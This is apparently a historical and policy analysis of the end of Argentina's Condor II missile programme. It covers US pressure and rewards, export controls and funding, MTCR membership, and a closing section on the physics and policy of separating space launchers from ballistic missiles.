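Following the theory does not mean giving in on everything. The Menem government kept attacking American farm subsidies, which lowered world grain prices and took customers from Argentine farmers. On drug patents, as Busso describes, it sent Argentina's Congress the bill that Washington wanted but did not promise that it would pass, and the bill stalled. Both disputes directly affected Argentine incomes. The government gave way on the missile, which it believed had no such direct effect.

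The fourth premise is hard to test. If punishment can come at any time and in any field, a government can defend nearly any concession as insurance against it, and nobody can show afterwards what that insurance was worth. This is less of a problem for the Condor II than for other cases, because American officials stated several of the penalties openly. They told the head of the Air Force that Argentina would get no credits or assistance, and the embassy threatened to withhold the joint satellite.

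Much of the opposition's case is that rocket technology was an investment. A critic could argue this, and want to keep the factory, while accepting all of Escudé's premises. Blinder also asks why middling powers should give up space and military capabilities for collective security when the great powers won't. The answer from Escudé's first premise is that the great powers can punish states that refuse. This explains why a weak state might comply, but it doesn't make the rule fair.

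### What Argentina received outside space

Menem said in public that he wanted no reward. In December 1990 an Argentine journalist asked what the United States would do for Argentina, which had sent two ships to the coalition against Iraq. "We do not seek any counterpart or anything in return," Menem replied, adding that he would refuse it if offered. By 1993, however, his government hoped the United States would reward its new missile and nuclear policies with aircraft, technology and orders for an Argentine aeroplane.

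| Return | Date | Link to the Condor II |
|---|---|---|
| End of the US ban on arms sales to Argentina | 22 November 1989 | Coincidence |
| US backing for IMF credit and debt relief | Mainly from November 1991 | Real, but economic reform mattered too |
| $2.5 million grant to refit four Hercules transport aircraft | 17 October 1991 | Probable |
| Purchase of Skyhawk combat aircraft | Announced 1 May 1992 | Probable |
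| Memorandum on sales of advanced technology | 13 February 1993 | Strong, shared with nuclear policy |
| Menem's private meeting with Clinton | Late June 1993 | One cause among several |
| US orders for the Pampa training aircraft | Never came | Hoped for from 1990 |

Busso lists the end of the arms ban among the direct or indirect results of Menem's alignment with the United States. But the US Congress had imposed the ban over the military government's human rights abuses, and it lifted the ban two months after Menem announced that he would continue the missile. The repeal can't have been a reward for cancelling the missile, because the government had not yet announced the cancellation.

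The link to debt relief is much better supported. According to Busso, Washington tied the destruction of the missile directly to military cooperation, technology and support for Argentina's economic policy. In November 1991, six months after the decree, US Treasury Secretary Nicholas Brady publicly endorsed Cavallo's economic programme. Busso says this endorsement persuaded the IMF to grant a medium-term credit, which opened the way to the Brady Plan, an American scheme to reduce developing countries' debts to banks.

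Cavallo's reforms were also a condition of this help. Busso attributes many of the gains in economic relations to Argentina's own efforts at stabilisation, and calls the benefits of alignment real but not overwhelming. Cancelling the missile therefore probably removed an obstacle to debt relief but did less than the reforms to secure it. It is hard to say how much worse Argentina's terms would have been if it had kept the missile.

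The technology memorandum came two weeks after the first shipment of missile parts reached Spain. It allowed Argentina to buy advanced computers, nuclear technology and aeronautical guidance systems from the United States. In return, Argentina accepted controls on both what it bought and what it developed itself. An unnamed American official told the press that the agreement showed confidence in how Argentina would handle dangerous technology. Washington is unlikely to have had that confidence about guidance systems while the Air Force was building a missile that lacked one. But Argentina had also accepted tighter controls on its nuclear programme, and a foreign official told the Los Angeles Times that this decision and the decision to give up the missile had together opened up technologies previously out of reach.

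Argentina gained permission to buy advanced technology, but it still had to find the money. Camilión, the defence minister, said the country would need telecommunications equipment, satellites and supercomputers, among other things. He conceded to the Los Angeles Times that access to such technology was not indispensable in 1993, but he had no doubt that it would be by the end of the decade.

Juliá, who had resisted the missile's dismantling as head of the Air Force, announced the purchase of 40 Skyhawks himself. Britain lobbied Washington against the sale, especially against modern radars for the aircraft, and Chile complained that the sale would upset the regional military balance. Clinton's government overrode Britain's objections. Busso considers the sale a fitting response to Argentina's new policies, and reports that the Air Force looked for something to offset the loss of the missile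 once it knew it could not save it. Compensation is therefore a plausible motive, but there is no record of an explicit swap. Some Air Force officers doubted that the aircraft were worth the money.

According to NTI's chronology, the *New York Times* described Argentina in November 1993 as the closest ally of the United States in South America. It cited the end of the Condor, the end of what it called a nuclear weapons programme, and Argentine support in the Gulf War. By then Menem had become the first Latin American president Clinton received privately. Cancelling the missile clearly contributed to these good relations, but nobody can say exactly how much.

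When Menem's government froze the project in April 1990, it also expected easier access to the American aircraft market, where it wanted to sell the Pampa, a training jet. Blinder writes that the United States promised to buy Argentine trainers but never did. Busso describes a competitive tender that Argentina had entered, which suggests that the promise was never firm.

Trade also disappointed the government. In 1992 Argentina sold the United States about $1.4 billion of goods and bought $3.2 billion, leaving the largest bilateral deficit in 13 years. American investors had supplied only about an eighth of the money raised from privatisations by July 1993. These figures count against the more extravagant hopes for the alliance, but they are weak evidence against cancelling the missile, since much of the increase in imports was in capital goods and the deficit opened up after Argentina introduced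 its new currency law in April 1991.

### The charge of surrender

Ernesto Crespo, who had run the Air Force under Alfonsín, told a magazine in January 1991 that he had made the Condor happen. He said that Argentina would become a "banana republic" without the missile. The phrase had force because a foreign government objected to an Argentine factory, its ambassador lobbied one minister after another, and the Argentine government complied.

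Menem's conduct gave the charge some support. On 6 May 1991 he denied that the United States or Europe had applied any pressure, a year after admitting that he wanted to avoid a confrontation. In February 1993 Todman sent an unofficial request for the guidance computers, and two versions of it circulated because the foreign ministry had deleted two paragraphs, which included American thanks for the dismantling so far. Busso doubts that Argentina could have withstood American pressure, but still describes Menem's diplomacy as overacted and criticises him for unnecessary concessions.

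Cavallo answered Crespo in person in a heated exchange in May 1991. He attacked the military's association with Iraq and said that someone had committed Argentina to exporting the technology illegally, without involving the foreign or economy ministries. Crespo replied that Iraq had put in no money and that Argentina had sent only motors to the Middle East, not missiles. This was a poor defence, because the motor is a large part of a solid-fuel missile and UN inspectors later found two of the motors in Iraq. The Air Force was not united behind Crespo. In March 1993 one of its senior officers, speaking anonymously, called the whole project "a great fraud".

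Cavallo was right that Argentina had depended on foreign firms and customers, but importing technology, as most countries do, does not oblige a country to let a foreign ambassador decide what it does with that technology. Cavallo's reply therefore does not answer Crespo's complaint about who had made the decision. Escudé meant his second premise to settle whether that complaint should have outweighed the debt.

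In 1997, when Brazil was about to launch its VLS satellite rocket, Alfonsín called the cancellation a "useless, anti-Argentine, and unnecessary gesture" made to satisfy American demands. (NTI's chronology gives the impossible date of 31 November, but the newspaper it cites appeared on 31 October.) Andrés Cisneros, the deputy foreign minister, replied that the Condor had been a clandestine operation, begun by the military government and continued by Alfonsín, without controls or international safeguards. He said Brazil had its own launcher because "it did things correctly" and followed the MTCR.

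The first half of Cisneros's reply is largely fair, because Alfonsín had authorised the foreign contracts by secret decree and the partners wanted a weapon. It is less fair to blame Alfonsín for the absence of international safeguards, since none existed for missiles.

The comparison with Brazil is weaker. Blinder reproduces a memorandum to Di Tella, apparently by Cisneros, which claims that Brazil's space activity had never included making missiles. But Brazil did have military missile projects, which it gave up before joining the MTCR. Brazil's VLS launcher had also not yet flown when Cisneros praised it. If Brazil could join with a launcher, the regime's rules did not require members to give up all large rockets, which was close to what the Radicals had been saying. Cisneros could still reply that Argentina's project was a weapon from the start, as the memorandum argues at some length.

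### Lost skills and the risk of a precedent

Blinder, who works at a research centre for the history of science and technology, compares the Condor II with the V-2, the ballistic missile that Germany fired at London in 1944. After the war, the United States and the Soviet Union seized the V-2's engineers, plans and motors and used them to build their own rocket programmes. They had no such interest in the Condor II because they were already far ahead. In his account, the United States and Britain only wanted to get rid of it. He draws on Immanuel Wallerstein's theory of a world economy divided between a rich core and a dependent periphery, and sees control of advanced technology as one way the core keeps its lead.

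How much Argentina lost depends on how much of the missile it had mastered. The journalists Barcelona and Villalonga, whose account Blinder follows, wrote that the country had mastered all of it, including the fuel, the seamless casings, the motor, the steering and the guidance. But Blinder also quotes interviewees who said that the guidance was still in development, and Juliá had told the Americans much the same in 1989. Argentina therefore more likely lost a working knowledge of large solid-fuel motors and a team used to building them. The engineers kept their skills but dispersed, with some later finding civilian space work in Córdoba and others leaving for the United States.

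One of Blinder's interviewees also expected wider benefits for industry. He pointed to a 1986 plan to build an aircraft with Brazil's Embraer, and regretted that Brazil now sells aircraft abroad without Argentina. Little connects the end of that venture with the cancellation of the missile, though the idea that rocket work trains engineers for other industries is reasonable.

Busso thought the greatest disadvantage of the cancellation was the precedent, because once Argentina had dropped one sensitive technology under pressure, developed countries might press it to drop others. A possible example came in February 1992, when the government halted nuclear exports to Iran at a cost of $18 million. Dante Caputo, who had been Alfonsín's foreign minister, accused Di Tella of "technological apartheid". Caputo argued that these were legitimate sales to developing countries, and that the International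 Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate, had itself asked for Argentina's work on the Tehran research reactor. American officials called the loss regrettable but necessary.

The timing is consistent with Busso's worry but does not prove it. The United States had quarrelled with Argentina over nuclear policy since the Carter administration in the 1970s and had pressed many other countries on the subject, so it would probably have objected to the Iranian sales even if Argentina had kept the missile.

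### The Radical deputies' alternative

In March 1993 the Radical Civic Union's deputies proposed keeping some of the technology without opposing the United States over the missile. They supported Argentina's entry into the MTCR but urged the government to refuse what they understood to be an American demand to destroy the solid-fuel mixing equipment at Falda del Carmen. They said Argentina had a sovereign right to a plant for solid-fuel components, under international safeguards to guarantee its peaceful use, and that destroying the plant would "add nothing to matters of international security".

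This proposal deserves more weight than Crespo's or Alfonsín's rhetoric because it would have given the government most of what it wanted. It would have ended the missile and put the plant under outside supervision. It was compatible with the MTCR's Guidelines, which restrict only exports. It also had a recent model in the 1991 agreement between Argentina and Brazil to open their nuclear programmes to international inspection, after which both kept their nuclear industries. Busso admired that agreement because a change made jointly with a neighbour did not look like a one-sided concession to Washington.

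However, inspecting a rocket-fuel factory would have required a new system. The IAEA could inspect nuclear plants, but the MTCR had no inspectors. Even with such a system, inspectors could have counted the motors the factory produced, but a later government could still have expelled them and used the same mixers for missiles.

They would also have needed an accurate inventory, which the Air Force had spent two years obstructing. In June 1993, three months after the deputies' appeal, two Condor launchers turned up in a shed beside an abandoned house, on land next to the factory. Blinder cites the defence ministry as saying they had been hidden there. A supervised plant might have been safe enough under a civilian agency that knew what it owned, but CONAE did not yet have an accurate inventory.

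In any case, the Americans were not offering these terms. They wanted Argentina to give up the fuel mixer and the grinder with the rest, and could have vetoed its membership if it refused.

A bargain of this kind may have been possible earlier. According to NTI's chronology, Cavallo and Lawrence Eagleburger, the American deputy secretary of state, reached a verbal understanding in September 1990 that Argentina would not export missile technology, that its missile development would be transparent, and that the two countries would cooperate. These terms seem to imply that some rocket work would continue. As late as February 1991, Di Tella announced that Secretary of State James Baker had agreed to consider reusing Condor technology in a joint space project.

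Agreeing to consider a project did not mean accepting it, and by May of that year Todman was asking for the plant to be destroyed. American inspectors had already ended their January tour unconvinced that the programme was over. The Air Force wanted to save the factory more than anyone, but its own secrecy probably did much to ruin the best chance of doing so.

In 1993 Argentina could also have stayed outside the MTCR as an adherent and kept its machines. But it would have lost American sponsorship and put at risk the technology memorandum signed a month before the deputies spoke. That might have been worth it to someone who saw the solid-fuel plant as the beginning of a national rocket industry, but it made little sense for a government that was counting on American support over its debts.

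Menem's ministers tried to get part of what the Radical deputies wanted by stalling over the factory's equipment instead of claiming a right to it. If the disputed machines were still at Falda del Carmen when the MTCR admitted Argentina, the country had kept much of the equipment the Radicals asked for, but without the recognised right to it or the safeguards they also wanted.

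## What ended the Condor II: export controls, lack of money or promised rewards

Whether Argentina made a good bargain depends partly on how much it still had to give up. If foreign governments had already stopped the missile by cutting off its suppliers, or if the money had run out, Menem gave up a stalled project, and the United States got mainly a factory and some containers of parts in return. Development seems to have all but stopped by the middle of 1989, about the time he took office. It is harder to establish whether export controls or lack of money stopped it, because the controls probably caused some of the shortage.

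### The American claim of success

In September 1999 Robert Walpole, the US national intelligence officer for strategic and nuclear programmes, testified to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee about missile threats to the United States. According to NTI's chronology, he cited the Condor II as a case where American non-proliferation efforts and the MTCR "worked extremely well and put a stop to the program". He said that a finished Condor would have made North Korea's No Dong and Taepo Dong I missiles "look like toys".

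Michael Hardin went further in a speech five months later. The Carnegie Endowment's *Missile Defense and Missile Non-Proliferation* (2000), the record of the event, identifies him as a former senior analyst on missile proliferation at the CIA director's non-proliferation centre. Hardin called the Condor II the most successful and significant case of missile non-proliferation. He said that designs for much larger missiles, including intercontinental ones, had also been based on it, and that stopping any missile before production was the most economical defence against it.

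Both men knew the subject well, and Walpole had followed the Condor II closely at the State Department. But he was judging a policy that his former department had helped carry out. He was also speaking to a committee whose chairman, Jesse Helms, was threatening to leave the government without an assistant secretary for non-proliferation. In the remarks the chronology quotes, neither man offers evidence that the policy, rather than something else, stopped the missile, and Hardin mostly discusses the missile's design.

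The success may also have been incomplete. A week after Hardin's speech, *Jane's Defence Weekly* reported that Israeli and American intelligence sources believed Egypt had passed Condor technology to North Korea. If they were right, stopping the missile in Argentina did not keep its technology from North Korea, whose missiles Walpole had compared with the Condor.

### A project already short of money

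The rival explanation is that the Condor II was failing anyway. In 1984, three years before the MTCR existed, the head of the Air Force, Teodoro Waldner, was running out of funds for it and gave priority to the Pampa training aircraft. The plant at Falda del Carmen cost $300 million. Saudi Arabia reportedly put $1 billion into Swiss banks to support the project. A 1984 internal memo by the American firm Honeywell mentions the same sum, but relies on a consultant for it. Some of the Arab money went on lavish bonuses at MBB, the German aerospace firm, and on parts bought well above the market price.

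The project also fell behind schedule. Its engineers missed their target of a test launch by the end of 1985, and in late 1988 they were still stuck on the link between guidance and control. In September 1989 Juliá told American officials that work on guidance had stopped months before for lack of funds. Egypt withdrew the same month. Consen, the company at the centre of the supplier network, had filed for bankruptcy in Switzerland on 30 June, and by November 1990 its sister companies were also in liquidation.

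According to NTI's overview, which cites Scott Tollefson's 1993 study of the missile's demise, Iraq stopped funding the project in 1989, by which time the war with Iran had ended and oil prices had dipped. The overview also cites Dinshaw Mistry's estimate in *Containing Missile Proliferation* (2003) that Argentina would have needed at least $6.6 billion to continue without its partners. That seems high, since it is more than twice what the three countries agreed to spend in 1984, but even half as much would have been very hard to find. When Menem took office, Argentina was $4 billion behind on a foreign debt of $64 billion, and prices were rising by 150% a month.

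Juliá had an obvious reason to play the project down in Washington, so his word alone would not be enough. But the CIA also concluded in June 1990 that the programme had virtually stopped in Argentina and Egypt by July 1989, so the halt is fairly certain. Its cause is open to dispute. The chronology's entry attributes the halt to international pressure, the MTCR and technical difficulties, and does not mention money, but it also cites a book by the journalists Barcelona and Villalonga, so the list may not be entirely the CIA's.

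### How export controls could have caused the shortage

The US Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) reported in April 1990 that the solid-fuel missile projects in Egypt, Argentina and Iraq depended heavily on Western technology from the Consen group, and that the Consen companies needed those customers to stay in business. If a government blocked a part, the work fell behind and the customers had less reason to pay. Without their payments, Consen could not buy the next part. A shortage of money in 1989 could therefore have resulted from export controls a year or two earlier.

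Several events fit this account. Early in 1988 Italian officials discovered four stabilising fins for the Condor, and under American pressure their government ordered the fins destroyed. Italian production of the fins was still stalled at the end of the year, so the man in charge of it decided to make them at Falda del Carmen instead, along with the airframes. Also in 1988, Egypt threatened to cut its funding because Consen had fallen behind.

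Export rules tightened during the 1980s. In 1983, for example, an Italian firm legally sold the Argentine programme three American-made mixers for solid fuel, but in October 1988 American officials blocked the sale of such mixers to Iraq.

Earlier restrictions had less effect because the suppliers found ways round them. The US State Department refused to let Egypt have fuel-air explosives, which spread a cloud of fuel and then ignite it. But in 1984 Honeywell's British subsidiary agreed to study them for the Egyptian defence ministry through one of the Consen companies. In June 1985 MBB's Karl Adolf Hammer told an Argentine brigadier that political pressure prevented the firm from continuing with the Condor II, and offered to move the work abroad with a group of its experts. In August 1987, four months after the MTCR began, Alfonsín's government formally agreed to let missile work move to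 Argentina. Consen started channelling technology through Monaco the following year.

The DIA thought that the MTCR had made covert cooperation more important to the network. This hid some of the trade, but it also left the programme dependent on people whom prosecutors could charge with smuggling.

In 1988, after federal investigations that began in 1986, the American authorities charged Abdelkader Helmy, an Egyptian-born scientist in the United States, with conspiring to export missile materials for the Condor II. He later pleaded guilty to illegally exporting 436 pounds (about 200 kg) of a carbon fabric called MX-4926. Rocket builders use it to line nozzles, where it wears away slowly in the hot exhaust and protects the structure behind it.

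President Hosni Mubarak dismissed his defence minister, Abdel Halim Abu Ghazala, for his part in the smuggling. The chronology dates the dismissal to April 1989, five months before Egypt publicly left the project. NTI's overview quotes the historian Owen Sirrs, who concluded that the indictment of Helmy and his associates "broke up the Condor II network". In September 1989 the DIA told the federal prosecutor in California that the missile would probably not have been completed without the restricted technology Helmy's group obtained.

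That assessment calls for some caution, since it went to a prosecutor who had an interest in showing how much harm the defendants had done. Sirrs's conclusion also seems a little strong, because seven months after writing to the prosecutor, the DIA was still describing a working relationship between Consen and its three customers.

Egypt's motive is uncertain too. Barcelona and Villalonga wrote that Egypt left in 1988 because it no longer had the money. John Kelly, an American official, told Congress about the withdrawal in September 1989 but gave no reason. Embarrassment over the smuggling case might well have made the government less willing to pay, so the case and a lack of money could both have contributed.

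The order of events suggests that export controls did much of the damage. The fins were destroyed and Helmy was charged before Consen went bankrupt and, on Tollefson's date, before Iraq stopped paying. But the Iran–Iraq War ended in August 1988, in the middle of this sequence, and its end could have led Iraq to cut spending whatever happened to the suppliers.

Violence and threats also put pressure on the project. In May 1988 a bomb destroyed the car of Consen's director, Ekkehard Schrotz, apparently in an attempt to disrupt the project. Suspicion fell on Israeli agents, though a little-known pro-Iranian group claimed the attack. Late that year another bomb exploded in front of a truck due to take German and Italian technicians to the Egyptian missile plant. When the Consen companies were closing in 1990, a British newspaper reported that MBB's former specialists had retired because of bad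 publicity, government pressure and threats to their safety.

Some of the pressure on the Condor II's European suppliers came from individual governments rather than the MTCR. In 1984 Margaret Thatcher was pressing West Germany to end its part in the project, and MBB complained of political pressure two years before the regime began. Italy at first had no adequate law to enforce the regime. Italian police arrested nine former employees of SNIA, the Fiat subsidiary, in July 1989, but the courts cleared them in 1992 because they had acted before Italy passed its law on arms and military technology exports. American pressure on SNIA seems to have worked faster. The United States withheld technology from the firm and resumed exports in April 1988, once Italy had addressed American concerns about sales to Argentina.

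Export controls and the investigations that enforced them probably caused a substantial part of the shortage, but they can't explain Waldner's lack of funds in 1984. They also don't fully explain the guidance problem, which may have been an ordinary engineering failure.

### The CIA's fear that the project would continue in Iraq

In June 1990 the CIA did not believe that export controls or a lack of money had ended the Condor II by 1989. It warned that Argentina and Egypt might continue the missile through Iraq, despite their statements about withdrawing. It expected closer ties between Iraq and Argentina, and thought Iraq would be the first of the three to produce the missile.

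Iraq had started building its own Condor II plants in mid-1987. From February 1988 the Atlanta branch of an Italian bank, Banca Nazionale del Lavoro, financed between $600 million and $1 billion of Iraqi orders for the Condor II and other military programmes. Part of the money went to the Iraqi firm that had contracted with Consen. Iraq therefore seems to have still been able to afford the missile, and may have stopped paying for development in Argentina because it preferred to spend the money at home.

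The CIA judged that Iraq's missile projects would be "difficult, if not impossible, to stop". It estimated that Iraq could start producing the Condor II by the early 1990s with continued foreign help, and by the mid-to-late 1990s without it. On this estimate, even ending all foreign help would have delayed the Iraqi missile by several years but not prevented it, a much smaller effect than Walpole claimed for export controls.

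The agency relied largely on what it knew of Iraqi purchasing, which was better evidence of Iraq's aims than of Argentina's. Its concern still had some basis, since Argentine engineers were reportedly present in December 1989 when Iraq launched the al-Abid, a larger rocket than the Condor II. In April 1990 the head of the Condor project, whom a Spanish news agency called Louis Guerrero, reportedly said that the United States had never forgiven Argentina for transferring technology that helped Iraq build its own missiles.

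### The Gulf War and Menem's change of policy

After Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, UN sanctions cut it off as a customer, and it could no longer host the project. The Gulf War can't explain why Argentina stopped development or broke with its partners, because Menem's government had frozen the project and cancelled the contracts with the Consen affiliates before the invasion. But the war made a revival much less likely and gave the Americans a stronger reason to demand the remaining hardware.

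Menem's foreign policy came too late to have caused the original shortage of money or the halt, but it may have kept the programme from recovering. According to Cavallo, Menem told Gaddafi at their meeting in September 1989 that the missile was ineffective and had no guidance system. Gaddafi replied that even an unguided missile would suit Libya as long as it worried the Americans. If this account is accurate, a government willing to defy Washington might have found new money for the Condor II. Menem's alignment with the United States closed off that option.

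According to NTI's overview, Tollefson attributed Menem's turn to the West partly to the Soviet collapse in 1991, which cost Argentina one of its most important trading partners. The collapse is a doubtful explanation for the missile's cancellation, because the Soviet Union broke up in December 1991, seven months after Menem signed the decree to dismantle the Condor II. The Soviet decline before then could have influenced him, but he was already promising Bush in October 1990 that the programme was over.

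### Stopping the work and giving up the plant

Much of the disagreement comes from treating the end of the missile's development and the surrender of its plant and parts as one outcome. A cause that came too late to end development may still explain why Argentina gave up the plant and parts.

| Possible cause | End of development, by mid-1989 | Surrender of plant and parts, 1991–93 |
|---|---|---|
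| Controls and prosecutions aimed at suppliers | Strong evidence | Weak: the network had already collapsed |
| Loss of Iraqi and Egyptian money | Strong evidence | Weak: keeping idle equipment cost little |
| American threats over credit and assistance | Weak: the explicit threat came in September 1989 | Strong evidence |
| Gulf War | None: it came a year later | Some: it made American demands more urgent |
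| Offer of MTCR membership | None: there is no record of an offer | Some, mainly in 1992–93 |

Washington threatened Argentina's access to credit only after guidance work on the missile had stopped. In September 1988, while Argentina was negotiating over its debts, the *Guardian* reported that the Reagan administration seemed disinclined to press it about the missile. American pressure had helped to stop a public launch in August, and American officials raised the subject with Argentine ministers that autumn. But the pressure that did most to end development was on foreign companies and governments.

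The surrender of the plant and parts needs a separate explanation because the Air Force could have left them where they were. In March 1993 Todman, the American ambassador, said that Falda del Carmen still had enough infrastructure to restart the programme. A government that only lacked money had good reason to keep the equipment until it could afford to resume work, and the Air Force tried to keep it.

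Membership of the MTCR can't have affected the end of development. In 1988 the regime's founding members were still working out how to block the Condor II. NTI's chronology first records Argentine interest in joining on 5 May 1991, when González described membership as a way to show that the country was not in an arms race. By then the ministers had agreed among themselves to deactivate the missile. Joining was at first a sign of good faith that Argentina could offer, and little evidence suggests that it persuaded anyone in the cabinet.

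Membership became more of a reward later, when the United States offered to sponsor Argentina in return for all the sensitive material. The shipment dates fit this offer, so the prospect of membership probably affected how much Argentina handed over and how soon.

The United States was offering other things at the same time, including the memorandum on advanced technology, and had never withdrawn its threats. The effect of membership is therefore inseparable from these, particularly since an American veto could have kept Argentina out. The Air Force officers who were hiding the parts also had little to gain from joining an export-control regime, which may be why the foreign ministry was eager to join two years before the last guidance systems appeared.

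American influence over Argentina's credit and foreign relations explains the decision of May 1991 better than membership in the Missile Technology Control Regime does. Membership helped mainly with carrying out the decision. The hypothesis that money and pressure ended the missile's development, while membership secured its surrender, is therefore about half right.

### What scholars conclude, and which records would settle it

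None of the scholars whom NTI cites offers a single cause for both the missile's cancellation and Argentina's entry into the regime. Sirrs puts the most weight on the American campaign against the suppliers. Tollefson adds the loss of Iraqi money and Argentina's new foreign policy. Mistry's estimate supports the argument from cost, but NTI's overview also cites his book for the point that American technology transfers coincided with the programme's end in 1993.

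Investigations of the network sped up in 1988 after American officials exposed an Egyptian spy ring and Alan Friedman published a book on Fiat's role. The chronology cites Wyn Bowen's *The Politics of Ballistic Missile Proliferation* (2000) and Busso's book for this.

Busso comes closest to explaining the halt in work and the dismantling separately. She attributes the halt to a lack of money and foreign support, and treats the dismantling as a response to American conditions. But "foreign support" covers both the partners' money and the suppliers' parts, so her account doesn't settle how far export controls caused the shortage.

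Consen's bankruptcy papers would be the best source, because they might show when Iraq and Egypt stopped paying and what reasons they gave. If the customers withheld payment over deliveries that Consen had missed because governments refused licences or seized parts, Walpole's claim would be largely right about the end of development. If Iraq stopped paying while Consen was still delivering, the case for a shortage of money independent of export controls would be much stronger. The Air Force's orders for guidance equipment, with the suppliers' replies, could show whether its engineers lacked parts or had them but could not make the system work.

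The minutes of the Argentine cabinet meetings in April and May 1991 would help explain why Argentina surrendered the plant and parts, as would American cables showing when Washington first promised to support its membership and on what conditions. Some American papers on the Condor II are public, but with important passages missing. The State Department blacked out every talking point in its January 1988 briefing for the Italian government before releasing it.

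Camilión, the Argentine defence minister, promised in September 1993 to open the Condor II archives, and Menem announced in April 1996 that he would declassify all decrees on arms exports since 1983. The decrees can show which sales the presidents authorised but are unlikely to explain why the customers stopped paying.

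## Whether a space launcher can be separated from a missile

By 1993 Argentina, Brazil and South Africa had all applied to join the MTCR, and its members had to decide which rockets a new member could keep. The decision was difficult for satellite launchers, which the regime lists with ballistic missiles. Members could offer help with a launcher as a reward for giving up missiles, but unless the country could reliably keep the launcher civilian, their help might lead to a missile with a longer range than the one it had renounced.

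### What the two rockets share

Chow (1993) compared space launchers and missiles in *Emerging National Space Launch Programs*, a study for RAND, an American research institute working for the Pentagon. A missile can use a launcher's motors, guidance, structure and stage-separation mechanism, and the same equipment can make and launch both. For example, Indian and foreign sources reported that the first stage of India's SLV-3 launcher was identical to that of the Agni, a missile with a range of 2,500 km.

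The differences come from what happens at the end of the flight and from how armed forces use their rockets.

| | Space launcher | Ballistic missile |
|---|---|---|
| Re-entry | The satellite stays in orbit | The warhead has to survive the heat of re-entry |
| Accuracy | An error of more than 1 km often does no harm | An error of 1 km usually makes a conventional warhead useless |
| Mobility | Normally flies from a fixed site | Often travels on a truck, to escape attack |
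| Readiness | Can take days to prepare | Should fire at short notice |
| Numbers | A few a year | Dozens or hundreds |

Some of these gaps are narrower than they look. A launcher's guidance can be far too inaccurate for an American missile but still better than the Scud's, which misses by about 1,000 metres at a range of 300 km. Chow thought satellite navigation, which launch companies were starting to adopt, could cut the error to a few hundred metres. A space programme can also learn about re-entry without breaking any rule, by recovering film capsules from satellites or experiments from sounding rockets.

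Space launchers and missiles differ much more in how many are needed. Chow assumed, optimistically, that Brazil could win four small launches and two larger ones a year. Iraq fired as many as 189 al-Husayn missiles at Iran in under two months in 1988. A factory built to meet launch demand could not supply a campaign like that, though half a dozen rockets a year would be plenty for a state with a few nuclear warheads.

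### How much speed each task takes

How far a payload travels depends mainly on its speed when the motor stops. If one ignores air resistance and the curvature of the Earth, a payload released at speed v and angle θ lands at a distance of v² sin(2θ)/g, where g is the acceleration due to gravity, 9.81 m/s². The distance is greatest at 45°, where sin(2θ) equals 1. The maximum range R is then v²/g, which gives

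v = √(gR)

For 300 km this is √(9.81 × 300,000), or about 1,700 metres per second.

| Task | Speed needed | Energy per kilogram (300 km = 1) | Share of launch weight left when the fuel runs out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 km range | 1.7 km/s | 1 | 50% |
| 1,000 km range | 3.1 km/s | 3.3 | 29% |
| Low orbit | 7.8 km/s | 21 | 4% |

The last column comes from the rocket equation for a single-stage rocket, in which the share left is e^(−v/u) and u is the exhaust speed, assumed here to be 2.5 km/s, a reasonable figure for solid fuel. What is left includes the empty casing as well as the payload, and a solid motor's casing and nozzle weigh very roughly a tenth as much as its fuel. A single solid-fuel stage therefore can't reach orbit, even with no payload. Launchers reach orbit by dropping their empty stages on the way up.

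A rocket that can bring a small satellite to 7.8 km/s can, as a missile, bring a much heavier payload to 3.1 km/s. A launcher that can put only 100 kg into orbit can normally carry 500 kg well beyond 300 km, which puts it in Category I.

In *A Marie Kondo Moment for MTCR*, Tom Karako of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, reprints an account of how American officials chose that threshold in 1983. An expert at the Livermore weapons laboratory had estimated that the lightest nuclear payload a new nuclear state was likely to develop would weigh 450 to 1,000 kg. The officials took the 300 km figure from a map of Korea because it was about the shortest range that would interest military planners there.

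A short-range missile cannot launch a satellite without further development. Carrying its 500 kg load, the Condor II would have reached about two-fifths of the speed and a sixth of the energy per kilogram needed for orbit. To orbit a satellite, it would have needed at least one more stage, a much lighter load and guidance that could steer the load into a level path at the right height. Officials called it a satellite project, a description that could at best have applied to a later rocket.

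The formula works only for fairly short ranges. For 10,000 km it gives 9.9 km/s, which can't be right because it is faster than orbital speed. Accounting for the Earth's curvature gives a little over 7 km/s, so a launcher that reaches orbit already has the speed of an intercontinental missile. Real rockets also lose speed to gravity and air resistance on the way up, so they need more fuel than the table implies.

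Every launcher programme has to master stage separation, and staging matters for shorter-range missiles too. Chow's colleague Gerald Frost calculated that a mobile, solid-fuel, single-stage missile weighing 8,850 kg could carry a 500 kg warhead 675 km, and that a two-stage version of the same weight could carry it 1,000 km. The Condor II was designed to carry that payload 1,000 km.

### The case that no safeguard can work

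Henry Sokolski, who worked on non-proliferation at the Pentagon in the early 1990s, called the distinction between peaceful launchers and military missiles "spurious" in *Ending South Africa's Rocket Program* (1993). He recalled President Kennedy's remark that the only difference between the rocket that put John Glenn into orbit and those aimed at the Soviet Union was "attitude". He argued that production lines for launchers and intercontinental missiles are virtually identical, and that a government could reprogram a launcher within hours to fly at a target, too quickly for anyone to stop it. He is right about the flight path, but the launcher would still need a warhead and a re-entry vehicle, which someone would have to build and preferably test.

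Chow examined the idea of safeguards in more detail. He imagined a scheme in which international inspectors watched all critical launcher parts, plants and launch sites, and in which the country agreed not to flight-test any ballistic missile beyond a set range, such as 300 km. He conceded that inspectors could probably stop a country from diverting parts about as well as the IAEA stops it from diverting nuclear material. His objections were about what they couldn't stop:

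- While the country kept the rules, its engineers could apply what they learned from the launcher to missiles under 300 km, which the scheme would allow.
- They could test the launcher's stages separately, or fire the whole rocket steeply upwards so that it landed within 300 km, and learn how a much longer-ranged rocket behaves.
- Once the country abandoned the rules, it might have a missile with a range of 300 to 1,000 km within several months. A missile that flew well over 1,000 km could take two to five years, mostly because of re-entry and full-system tests.
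- Other governments would probably do little about it, because they would see a broken missile agreement as far less serious than a broken nuclear one.

Chow compared this with the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which bans nuclear explosives for peaceful purposes along with nuclear weapons because nobody can tell the two apart. He wrote that a space launcher is a "peaceful" ballistic missile. Under a strict nuclear regime that keeps plutonium and enrichment plants out of a country, other governments would have 18 to 24 months' warning before that country could extract plutonium for a bomb. He saw no way to get as much warning of a medium-range missile.

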